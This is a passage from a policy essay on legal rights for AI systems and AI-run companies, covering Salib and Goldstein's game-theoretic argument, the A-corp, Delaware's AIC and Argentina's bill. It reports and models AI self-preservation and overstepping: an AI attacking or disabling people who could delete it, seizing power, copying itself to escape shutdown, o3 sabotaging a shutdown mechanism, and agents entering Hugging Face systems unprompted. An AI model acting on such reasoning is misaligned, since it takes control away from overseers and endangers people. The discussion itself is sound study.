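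If a pair of headphones starts a fire, the victim can claim against the company and its insurer. A court might also get Circle to freeze the USDC, if someone has found the wallet address and the court acts before the agent hears of the case. With even a few minutes' warning, the agent could exchange the coins for bitcoin.

The rules would not catch a company that gave nobody cause to complain. If the headphones are safe, the bills are paid and the student is content with her fee, she will pass the test each year. Every document will name a responsible human even though the agent makes every decision.

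### Moving to a friendlier country

Critics of such rules argue that they would only move the activity elsewhere, and Argentina is already inviting it. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei, writing in the *Financial Times* in June, offered the "non-human corporation" together with low corporate tax and a pledge to leave AI unregulated. Argentina's bill still requires a responsible human, but the Slovak blogger Lopušek, in *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?*, thinks Europe's insistence on human responsibility will mean nothing once European firms pay monthly for services from entities registered in Buenos Aires.

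Shipping has faced the same problem for a century. Owners register ships under the flags of countries such as Panama and Liberia, which long had a reputation for lax supervision. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones, whatever flag they flew.

Much as a ship needs ports, an AI-run company needs banks to turn its takings into euros or dollars, courts to make its customers pay, and usually a cloud provider. These services are concentrated in a few countries. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had about 63% of the cloud market. The stablecoin issuer Circle is also American. A small group of governments could therefore set conditions for most AI-run companies that trade with the public, wherever those companies were formed.

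That is a good reply to the claim that rules in a few countries are pointless, but it relies heavily on the United States, whose government has just stopped collecting the names of companies' owners. The companies that would do the checking also profit from the traffic, since Coinbase runs the blockchain on which it promotes x402.

Denying access to European customers and courts does less to constrain an agent that only seeks to keep running and does not need to trade with the public. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns, citing an October 2026 post by Anthropic, that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to data centres. A cloud provider cannot check the identity of an agent that runs on somebody's home computers.

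## Would limited legal rights for AI be safer than none?

Most of the measures just described would shut an AI agent out of banks, courts and cloud services unless a human vouched for it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that denying capable AI systems legal rights is itself dangerous, because a system that can own nothing has little to lose by fighting its owners. They would let future AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

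Defenders of non-personhood say that an AI without rights is easy to switch off. Salib and Goldstein reply that being easy to switch off gives it a reason to resist. Their argument depends only on how a system would behave if its goals conflicted with people's, not on whether it is conscious.

### Why both sides would attack

The argument concerns systems that have somewhat different goals from their owners, can anticipate what people will do, and are roughly as capable as humans. People can switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would not need to bargain.

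Under present law, an AI system whose goals only partly match its owner's is property. The owner would want to retrain or delete it, since a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80%. Courts and police would back the owner. A system that foresaw this would have a reason to disable the people who could delete it before they acted.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so for humans it includes shutting the system down. The payoffs are illustrative:

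| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

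Threatening the AI with fines would not help, because it has no money and already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs are favourable. If the right makes an obedient AI's position worth 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500 from its work, the AI prefers obeying to attacking, and humans prefer using it to leaving it alone. But if an unanswered attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain exists, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to stay obedient, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. Humans also give something up with every concession, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it later.

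### How trade is meant to keep the peace

A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on small, ordinary deals instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

Contract law makes such deals safe. In their example of a sale, honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. If the seller can sue, the cheating buyer gets only 2, less than by paying. The AI would also need property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. And it would need the right to sue over deliberate harm, or people could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

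Each side gains only 3 from a single deal, compared with 5,000 from a surprise attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, which is more than it would get by attacking.

That figure assumes that an attacker forfeits everything it has earned from trade, because in the game it gets 5,000 in total whenever it attacks. A real attacker would probably keep much of what it had earned, so at every point it would be comparing 5,000 with the value of the trade still to come. If each deal has a probability q of being the last, future trade is worth 3 ÷ q, which exceeds 5,000 only when q is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, trade would be worth more to the AI than attacking only if it put the chance of trade ending within a year below about 20%, and an AI that expected a newer model to replace it might put the chance higher.

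Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would merely require more deals. That is true only below this threshold, which would rise if each deal were worth more.

Even on Salib and Goldstein's own figures, war remains possible. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking first, and the same is true of humans who expect an AI to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and see legal rights partly as a signal that people intend to trade.

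The evidence cited that trade reduces violence comes from humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. Nobody has tested whether trade would restrain an AI system that could copy itself.

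### What people could sell

Trade keeps peace between people and an AI only while people have something the AI wants. Once it has bought the resources it can use, people have only their labour left to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might find work even if AI were better at every job.

They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, so it could use its chips for work it valued more.

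The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people also need, such as electricity. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI in that position would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply. Data centres now need large amounts of both chips and electricity, and nobody knows which will be scarcer when AI can do most jobs.

Peaceful trade could also leave people with very little influence. Suppose each deal gave the AI 30 and humans 1. After 5,001 deals, humans would have 5,001 and the AI would have 150,030, about 97% of the total. Under the game's assumptions, neither side would gain by attacking. This would avert the violent takeover that worries Salib and Goldstein, but it would look much like the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

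### A company that humans own and AI runs

Goldstein and Salib also developed a more cautious proposal with the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel. Under the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company would hold the rights instead of the AI system. The company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would have to identify themselves, and any change of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded.

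The company would act only through a secure digital certificate. Its owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other AI systems, such as permission to spend $500 on brake pads. An order without the certificate would not bind the company.

Arbel and colleagues want this to solve two problems of identity. The first, "thin" identity, is linking an act to the human behind it. If the householder's seventeen AI copies had acted under one company's certificate, the FBI could have found the owner, though the owner would be liable only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

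"Thick" identity specifies which AI agent acted, so that the law can penalise it directly. Arbel and colleagues compare a world without thick identity to one in which the law could hold a shop liable for murders committed by an employee, but could not hold the employee liable. The shop may have had no way of knowing what the employee planned.

Penalties work only if they reach the wrongdoer. If the police always punished the wrong one of two identical twins, the guilty twin would have no reason to stop, unless she cared about her sister. With AI systems, it is often unclear how many agents there are. Many copies of a model may share one goal, or a single model may pursue different goals for different users.

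The A-corp is meant to solve this problem through financial incentives. An AI needs computing power to achieve its goals, and the company would own that computing power. An AI managing the company would therefore share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's money or break the law and incur damages. Companies whose managers chose badly would go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents that obey the law to protect their budgets.

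No such company exists, so this is a prediction. Some evidence suggests that AI systems respond to the relevant incentives. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. They also cite Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. These artificial tests suggest that some models act to avoid shutdown, but not that the threat of losing money would keep a system honest when it could escape detection.

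Human ownership also weakens the case for peace, because peace in Salib and Goldstein's game depends on the AI being able to count on keeping what it earns. An owner could presumably withdraw the profits or close the company, so the AI would control the computing budget only as long as the owner allowed it.

### Would A-corps speed up disempowerment?

A-corps would make it easier to leave businesses to software. The owner of the bicycle-parts company could use one without learning anything about her suppliers. But Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents to act with little supervision anyway. If they are right, the alternative to an A-corp is an AI that no court can identify or penalise and that is probably not under close human control. They also think an AI's need for resources, which others see as a reason to fear it, gives courts a way to influence it, because a court could take those resources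 away.

This answers part of the charge, since courts could deter fraud or hacking by such companies. But gradual disempowerment could happen through lawful choices, which courts would not penalise. Owners would still receive the profits, so people would not lose their income as quickly as if the AI systems owned the businesses. People without shares would depend on public payments funded by taxes.

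### A hundred companies with $50,000 each

A company that can pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, but AI makes it cheap to create companies that cannot pay. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper on this problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank.

Suppose an investor puts $5 million into a company whose AI runs delivery robots. If a robot seriously injures someone, the victim can collect up to $5 million. If the investor instead sets up 100 companies with $50,000 each, the victim can collect only $50,000, from the company whose robot caused the injury. The other 99 keep operating with $4.95 million between them. All 100 would comply with a law requiring each company to hold at least $50,000.

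Splitting the business also weakens the incentive to take care, as with any judgment-proof company. A $20,000 safety check that removes a 1% chance of a $5 million injury is worth buying for the large company, but not for one that can lose only $50,000.

Human businesses do this too. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man had allegedly split his taxi business into ten companies with two cabs each. New York's highest court ruled that the companies' lack of money was not enough to make him personally liable. But running 100 companies used to take a lot of administration, and Zucca argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create.

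Zucca would add up the liability of all entities under common control, so that the victim could reach the whole $5 million. The A-corp's public record of owners would help, unless the investor hired nominees. Hiring 100 nominees at £500 each would cost £50,000.

The second problem is that many companies may run on the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 0.4% chance a year of causing $1 million of harm. If their failures are unrelated, an insurer can expect about four claims a year and charge each company a little over $4,000. If one defect in the model causes all the failures, the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $1 billion at once.

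Insurance rules often require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. This defect would appear about once in 250 years, so an insurer could comply without holding any capital for it. Zucca warns that such rules can leave almost no reward for preventing rare failures that many entities share.

He would therefore make the developer liable for the model's defects and require it to hold capital to pay for them. If the 1,000 companies had $50 million between them, the developer would have to cover nearly all of the remaining $950 million. Financial rules require banks that sell bundled loans to keep only 5% of the risk, which here would be $47.5 million. These results come from an economic model, and their size would depend on how strongly failures are linked in practice.

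### Switching off an AI that has rights

Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari, among others, fear that an AI with rights might go to court to stop people from switching it off. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon respond by considering the hardest case, a future AI that American law treats as a natural person with a right to go on existing. They do not think today's language models qualify, and they take no position on whether anyone should build a system that would.

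Alexander and Simon's answer depends on the difference between suspending a system and deleting it. A suspended system can start again because its current state and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, stay in storage. American courts already weigh one person's rights against other people's safety and require fair procedures when the state restricts someone. For example, health officials can quarantine a person who has done nothing wrong, and that person can challenge the decision. Alexander and Simon conclude that the law would allow suspension in almost every case where safety required it, subject to regular review, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

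If a system can copy itself within minutes, officials would have to suspend it before any hearing and justify the decision afterwards. Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI system might carry out the safety review, which would let one AI system help decide when to restart another.

They also expect a system with rights to resist less, so the extra legal work might make shutdown easier. Nobody can test this until such systems exist. A milder version of the idea doesn't require personhood. Arbel and colleagues report that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because of the safety risks when models try to avoid shutdown. But a company can break such a promise, and an AI without rights could not enforce it.

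Salib and Goldstein's proposal is less compatible with an off-switch, because an AI with the right to sue over deliberate harm might be able to claim damages for its own deletion. They assume that people would override these rights after a serious attack.

### Can the rights be kept apart?

Leibo and colleagues argue that the law has options between full personhood and none. They draw on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share land and water and found that they often divide up ownership rights. A villager may be allowed to graze animals on a field but not to sell the field. Similarly, the law could make an AI system answerable for harm without giving it a vote.

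Their ownerless AI, which keeps earning money after its owner's death, would need mainly duties. A court could seize its funds or order its software to stop, much as it can arrest a ship. For this to work, the AI would need a lasting address, such as a public registration or a cryptographic identifier, through which a court could reach it. The AI would not need the right to sue anyone. The proposals therefore differ in who holds the rights and what those rights include:

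| Proposal | Who holds the rights | Main contents | Human owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein | The AI system | Contracts, property, suing over harm | Not required |
| Arbel and colleagues | A company that AI runs | Contracts, property, suing and being sued | Required and on public record |
| *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* | A future AI with the status of a natural person | Continued existence, subject to suspension | None |
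| Leibo and colleagues | Depends on the case | Chosen for the purpose, sometimes mostly duties | Not always |

Hoel and Aguirre doubt that AI could be given some legal rights without others, and expect limited rights to lead to further ones and eventually to human disempowerment. Hoel's example of corporate election spending partly supports this, because the US Supreme Court granted companies that right in steps, first for referendums in 1978 and then for candidate elections in 2010.

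Salib and Goldstein give examples of limited rights that have stayed limited. American courts enforce non-citizens' contracts, but non-citizens cannot vote in federal elections, and foreign companies operating abroad have no constitutional right to free speech. Salib and Goldstein take no firm view on political rights for AI, but would deny it any right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private.

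An AI might gain political power without political rights by paying people who have them. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the right to own property. An AI could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own capabilities without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. Ordinary damages would not deter violations, because an AI that secretly spent $1 million on improving itself might not yet have harmed anybody. The penalty would have to reflect how much power the AI had gained. The proposal depends on these duties, but no regulator has tried to enforce such duties against a system as capable as its inspectors.

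### When to grant rights

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant these rights too early than too late. They think an AI that people can still easily control would gain little from owning property, and granting the rights early would show its more capable successors that people are willing to trade. They consider today's systems easy to control. That view has been harder to maintain since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without anyone directing them to, although the agents were later contained.

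The main risk they see in granting rights early is that people might be unable to withdraw them. They answer that a failed attack by AI systems would quickly unite people against the systems. But people might lose influence gradually, with no attack to unite them. By the time they noticed, many might work for AI systems, sell to them or owe them money, and would have their own reasons for leaving the rights in place.

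## Will lawmakers keep AI out of legal personhood?

Lawmakers will probably keep refusing to make software a legal person, because few voters or businesses are asking for this. They face much more pressure to permit companies run by software. Delaware and Argentina are considering whether to allow such companies, and neither plan depends on states like Utah or Tennessee repealing their bans on AI personhood.

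### What holds the bans in place

The existing bans passed by large margins. Reversing Idaho's 50–17 House vote would require 17 supporters to change sides. Religious support for the principle extends well beyond the Republican sponsors in Ohio and Tennessee. The Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, teaches that only a human being, never a machine, is truly a moral agent. The Democrat behind Kentucky's proposal has a secular reason. She wants to stop people from avoiding responsibility by blaming software.

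Public opinion mostly favours the bans. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, published in full in 2025, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on creating it. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 American adults directly about personhood in a survey they reported in 2021. About a third would grant it to sentient AI in at least some cases, a smaller share than for any of the eight other groups in the survey, which included corporations, animals and the environment.

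Both surveys asked people to imagine a machine that can feel. Someone who would refuse rights to such a machine might still accept a company that uses software to sell headphones, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people would support banning AI-run companies. Opinion could also shift, since one in five people in the Sentience Institute's survey believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and more people now have AI companions.

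The bans have also lasted because they burden almost no one. When Idaho denied personhood to software, no business lost a customer, because software had never been a legal person there.

### How a ban could lose its force

A state legislature can repeal a ban on AI personhood by a simple majority. It could also leave the ban in place and pass a later statute that creates AI-run companies and exempts them from it. Judges would normally follow the newer and more specific law. None of the leading states for company registration has enacted a ban, so founders in a state with one can register an AI-run company elsewhere.

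Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of them. The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigned against an override, commissioned a YouGov poll in autumn 2025 in which opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

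A personhood ban is a poor target for the federal campaign against state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an act of Congress overrides it. The moratorium covered state laws that restrict AI systems in interstate commerce, whereas Utah's ban restricts judges, legislators and agencies, and developers can sell the same products there as before. Ohio's bill is more vulnerable to a challenge, because its duties to supervise AI systems and report incidents would fall on the businesses that Trump's order is meant to protect.

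Congress could also get around the bans by creating AI-run companies under federal law, much as it lets federal officials charter national banks. States would have to accept these companies. No such plan has advanced far in Congress, but one state is already drafting its own plan.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

In June 2026 a Delaware committee proposed legislation for a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage. A month later the state's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the founder of the firm Norm Ai, presented the plan to a national audience. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban would fail because businesses will use autonomous software anyway. They would rather give the software a legal form that people can sue. In 2023 Nay argued, much as Bayern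 does, that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge.

The artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would be a separate legal person. At the agent's direction, it could own and sell property, take on debts, and sue and be sued. It would have a single member, "a person or an entity", who would have to keep it adequately funded. The company would have to keep a log of its activities. The member would not be liable for the company's debts unless the member failed to fund it or used it to commit fraud or a wilful violation of law.

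AICs would operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules. A committee would decide which applicants to admit. Its members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court and the chair of the state's AI commission, along with outside lawyers and technologists. Each AIC would have to tell the people it deals with that it is a test company not endorsed by Delaware, when the test will end and how to complain. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. AICs could not engage in banking. The programme would end after 30 months unless legislators renewed it.

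AICs also seem to be allowed to take on other risky activities. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do. Asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he replied "fair enough", but said he did not believe a company would do it. Applicants could also ask the committee to exempt them from any Delaware regulation, statute or licensing requirement. Two members of the committee that proposed the plan could not predict which exemptions people would want.

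The plan's promoters stand to gain from its success. Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, sells compliance software, and The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that Nay's co-author is the official who would run the scheme. Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, from taxes and fees paid by more than two million companies. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to the state's revenue. When the billionaire Mark Cuban called in April for a state to let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox.

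Lawyers have raised doubts about the limit on liability. Jenkins (2026) asks in *Alternative Entities* why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He also reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the protection would work. One reason it might not is that limited liability covers a company's debts but not its owners' own carelessness. A member who chose an obviously unsuitable agent to run a chemical business could still face a negligence claim.

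Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to consider the bill in 2027. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes that AICs will then move from the sandbox into the state's ordinary company law.

### When the member is itself a company

An AIC's member could be a company, so there might be a human one or more layers further back, or none at all. If the member is an ordinary Delaware LLC with a human owner, the chain of ownership ends in a human. But the LLC's owner could also be another AIC, unless the final bill or the committee rules this out. The member could also be one of two LLCs that own each other, or a memberless LLC if Bayern is right that one can exist.

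During the trial, the admission committee can ask who is at the end of the ownership chain and reject an applicant who cannot answer. A clerk who registers thousands of companies would not have that discretion, and she could not find the member's owner in any Delaware or federal register. If AICs leave the sandbox without a rule that the chain must end in a human, chains that don't may go unnoticed.

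A corporate member also weakens the duty to fund the AIC. Suppose the committee requires an AIC to hold $500,000, but the member lets the balance fall to $100,000, and the AIC then causes $500,000 of harm. The victim collects $100,000 from the AIC and can pursue the member for the other $400,000, because the member broke its duty. A human member with savings and a house might have to pay all of it. If the member is an LLC with $5,000 in the bank, the victim gets only $5,000 more and loses $395,000, unless a court also holds the LLC's owners liable.

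Even a human member would have little to do under the plan that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe. She must supply the money, but they mention no duty to read the activity log or approve decisions. The log would help a court after an accident. Day to day, the software would run the company and keep the log, and the member could ignore both. The algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose would let its owners be just as passive, but it would at least put their names on a public record.

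### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies act. AI takes up only a small part of the bill's 277 articles. According to El Cronista, article 14 would create the "automated company", which does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. Its founding document would have to state that it is automated, and its name would have to include the word "Automatizada".

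The original article 14 covered liability in one sentence, which said an automated company would be liable with its own assets for harm its systems caused to others. It did not make any human responsible. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text also allowed AI agents to sit on a company's board. Even then, only the company would have been a legal person.

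Articles 258 to 265 create a second form, for DAOs. The bill was stricter on DAOs from the start, requiring each to appoint at least one human as its legal representative.

The Senate's committee on general legislation began its hearings on 24 June. According to Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas*, a judge and a prosecutor told senators that the law cannot attribute a fraud to anybody unless it can identify a human. The Argentine Industrial Union, the main manufacturers' association, asked for both new forms to be removed, saying they would create legal uncertainty. More than thirty civil society organisations made the same request, C5N's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs* reports. They feared that a legal representative would be formally responsible for a machine's decisions, a concern close to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

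In August the government agreed to change the companies bill. It needed allied parties' votes in the Senate, where it had just lost a vote on land ownership after refusing to compromise. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, negotiated wording that would require automated companies to have identifiable humans responsible for them, even if software makes some of the decisions. El Cronista's sources said that Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, helped write it. La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026) reports that he later told an AI conference that operation would be autonomous under human supervision.

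The change gives a victim a named human to pursue. Whether that human has any control depends on what the role requires, and the reports on the negotiations mention no minimum knowledge, powers or deposit, so a paid stand-in could probably fill it. Pessarini quotes the lawyer Pablo Serdán in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*. Serdán expects courts to struggle to blame even an identified human, because they would have to show fault or intent behind a decision that an algorithm made.

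Pessarini reports that the government's bill draws on an academic proposal by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. The bill left out the proposal's stronger safeguards, which included supervisory bodies, insurance, an off-switch, and a committee of humans who would share liability with the company.

The bill had not become law when Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November 2026. President Javier Milei called an extraordinary session for December with eleven items on its agenda. The companies bill is not on the list in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026), and the two chambers may debate only the listed matters, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026). Unless Milei adds the bill, it will have to wait until 2027. Senators can still change it.

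### Milei and Harari

The bill became known abroad when Milei and Sturzenegger wrote in the *Financial Times* on 3 June that Argentina would create companies that AI agents or robots could own as well as run. Human shareholders would be allowed but not required. Milei presented these companies as successors to the Dutch East India Company of 1602, an early model of limited liability.

Harari, who had already warned of companies with no human behind them, replied in the same newspaper that executives obey the law partly because they fear prison, which means nothing to an AI. He expected AI-run companies to become experts in exploiting legal loopholes and moving to whichever country has the weakest rules, and to break the law if their survival depended on it. He wrote that Milei hoped to turn Buenos Aires into a new Amsterdam but risked turning it into a new Batavia, the port in Java from which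 the Dutch East India Company ruled the local people for its own profit. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari.

Milei answered through the presidential office. According to Daily Maverick, he argued that legal personhood would make AI agents easier to govern, because the authorities could monitor, fine, disable or dissolve a registered company, or seize its assets. He also noted that Harari's best-known book, *Sapiens*, praises limited liability as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions.

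Milei is right that a court can act more easily against a registered company with a bank account than against an anonymous program with a crypto wallet. But dissolving a company does not delete the software, which could start trading through another company the next day. To disable an agent, an authority needs something like Kargieman's off-switch, which the bill does not provide. Agents without an owner also have no reason to register if they can earn money without doing so.

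Harari's point about prison applies fully to the bill as Milei first sent it. The amendment partly addresses it, because a court could jail the responsible human for a crime she committed. But it could not jail her for a fraud she knew nothing about, and she could easily remain unaware of fraud in a business run by software.

### Competing for company registrations

Law professor Lynn LoPucki predicted in 2018 that competition between governments would lead them to allow companies run by algorithms. His article *Algorithmic Entities* takes Bayern's claim that software can lawfully control an LLC and extends it to most kinds of company in most countries. Companies can also move to avoid a new rule. An LLC can usually convert into an LLC of another state by filing some papers and paying a fee, and it keeps its contracts and property.

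A government that wanted to stop software from controlling companies would also have to know which companies were controlled that way. American states would need a costly new system of checks to find out. The checks would annoy honest companies, and many would register elsewhere. The strict state would lose their fees, and the algorithm-run companies would keep operating under another state's law. LoPucki concluded that no government could effectively enforce limits on algorithmic control. He expected algorithm-run companies to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage.

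New Jersey's experience supports him. In the 1890s it let companies own shares in other companies, and so many firms moved there that their fees paid for much of the state's budget. In 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson persuaded the legislature to pass seven laws restricting monopolies and holding companies. Firms turned to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier, looser law in 1899. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions in 1917, but the companies did not come back.

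The LLC shows how fast a new legal form can spread. Wyoming created it in 1977, and for a decade hardly any state followed. In 1988 the federal tax authority ruled that an LLC could avoid the separate tax on corporations, and by 1996 every state had an LLC law. The states did not want to lose business to each other, but the new form was not worth having until the federal ruling.

Some scholars doubt that states compete this hard. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued that hardly any state except Delaware was seriously trying to attract large public companies, because most earned too little from registrations to care. This is less true now. Nevada and Texas are trying to attract companies that are unhappy with Delaware's judges, and Elon Musk has moved his own companies out of Delaware and urged others to leave.

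Delaware has more to gain from AICs than most states. If 100,000 AICs each paid $300 a year, the state would receive $30 million. If an AIC scandal hurt Delaware's reputation and cost it a tenth of its $2 billion in company revenue, it would lose $200 million. The new fees would exceed the expected loss unless the chance of such a scandal in a given year was above 15%. This comparison leaves out the harm to victims in other states, which Delaware would not bear.

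Delaware and Argentina have so far accepted limits even as they compete for this business. Delaware's plan puts the attorney general on the admission committee, and Argentina's senators insisted on a responsible human. If LoPucki is right, these limits will weaken once another state or country offers the same kind of company without them.

### Rivers and corporations

The bans on legal rights for nature have lasted, and no legislature appears to have repealed one. In 2019 Toledo's voters gave Lake Erie legal rights, and Ohio's legislature responded the same year with a law that stops anyone from suing in nature's name. A federal judge struck down Toledo's measure in 2020 because it was too vague. In 2020 Florida barred its local governments from granting rights to nature. That November, 89% of Orange County voters approved rights for their rivers and lakes anyway. A judge dismissed the first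 lawsuit under the county's measure in 2022 because the state law overrode it.

This record suggests that a ban can hold even against local majorities. But the people who wanted rights for lakes had little money, while farmers and developers supported the bans. In a dispute over AI-run companies, business interests would oppose a ban. The investors who hope to profit from these companies have money, lawyers and a governor who seems willing to help.

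The history of companies is less encouraging for the bans. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that a company's charter was a contract, which the state could not rewrite at will. Legislatures responded by reserving the power to change or cancel future charters, and Delaware could do the same with AICs. But legislatures could not similarly limit the constitutional rights that federal judges gave to companies from the 1880s onwards. A state statute cannot override a federal court's reading of the US Constitution, so a state's ban on AI personhood could not stop federal judges from giving constitutional rights to AI-run companies.

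Whether judges extend those rights depends on why companies have them. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), which gave family-owned companies religious protection, the Supreme Court said that when companies receive rights, "the purpose is to protect the rights of these people", meaning the humans connected with them. That reasoning would not justify rights for a company with no humans. But in its 1978 ruling on referendum spending, the court held that the value of speech to the public does not depend on who is speaking. A lawyer for an AI-run company would rely on that ruling, since voters might learn something from an argument that a machine wrote.

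Judges have begun to notice the difficulty. In 2024 Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a social media company that leaves decisions about posts to AI is still making choices that the First Amendment protects. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Neither set a general rule. A company with a human member would find it much easier to claim such rights than one without, which gives founders of AI-run companies a reason to keep a nominal human member.

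### What would make a ban last

A state could make its ban harder to repeal by putting it in the state constitution. In Idaho and Utah, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the members of each house and then a majority of voters. Idaho's ban received enough votes in the legislature to meet that threshold. Utah's got 19 votes in the 29-member Senate, one short of two-thirds. An amendment would protect the ban from later legislatures in the same state, but would do nothing about a company from Delaware. Utah could refuse to let an AIC open a local business, but the US Constitution limits its power to stop out-of-state companies from selling to its residents.

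A federal statute would cover every state, but one that simply forbade states to grant AI personhood might be struck down. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalise sports betting. The court held that Congress may regulate people and businesses but may not tell a state legislature which laws to pass. Congress could instead bar companies from interstate trade or from getting a tax number unless a human has the power to stop their software. Such a statute would be difficult to pass or repeal, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate.

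| Instrument | What it takes to adopt | How it could end | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | Simple majorities | A later simple majority | Companies from other states |
| Amendment to Utah's or Idaho's constitution | Two-thirds of each house and a referendum | The same process | Companies from other states |
| Federal statute | Majorities in Congress, usually with 60 senators | A later federal statute | Companies abroad that avoid American customers and banks |
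| Amendment to the US Constitution | Two-thirds of Congress and 38 states | The same process | Companies abroad |
| Treaty | Agreement between governments and two-thirds of the US Senate | A government withdraws | Countries that do not join |

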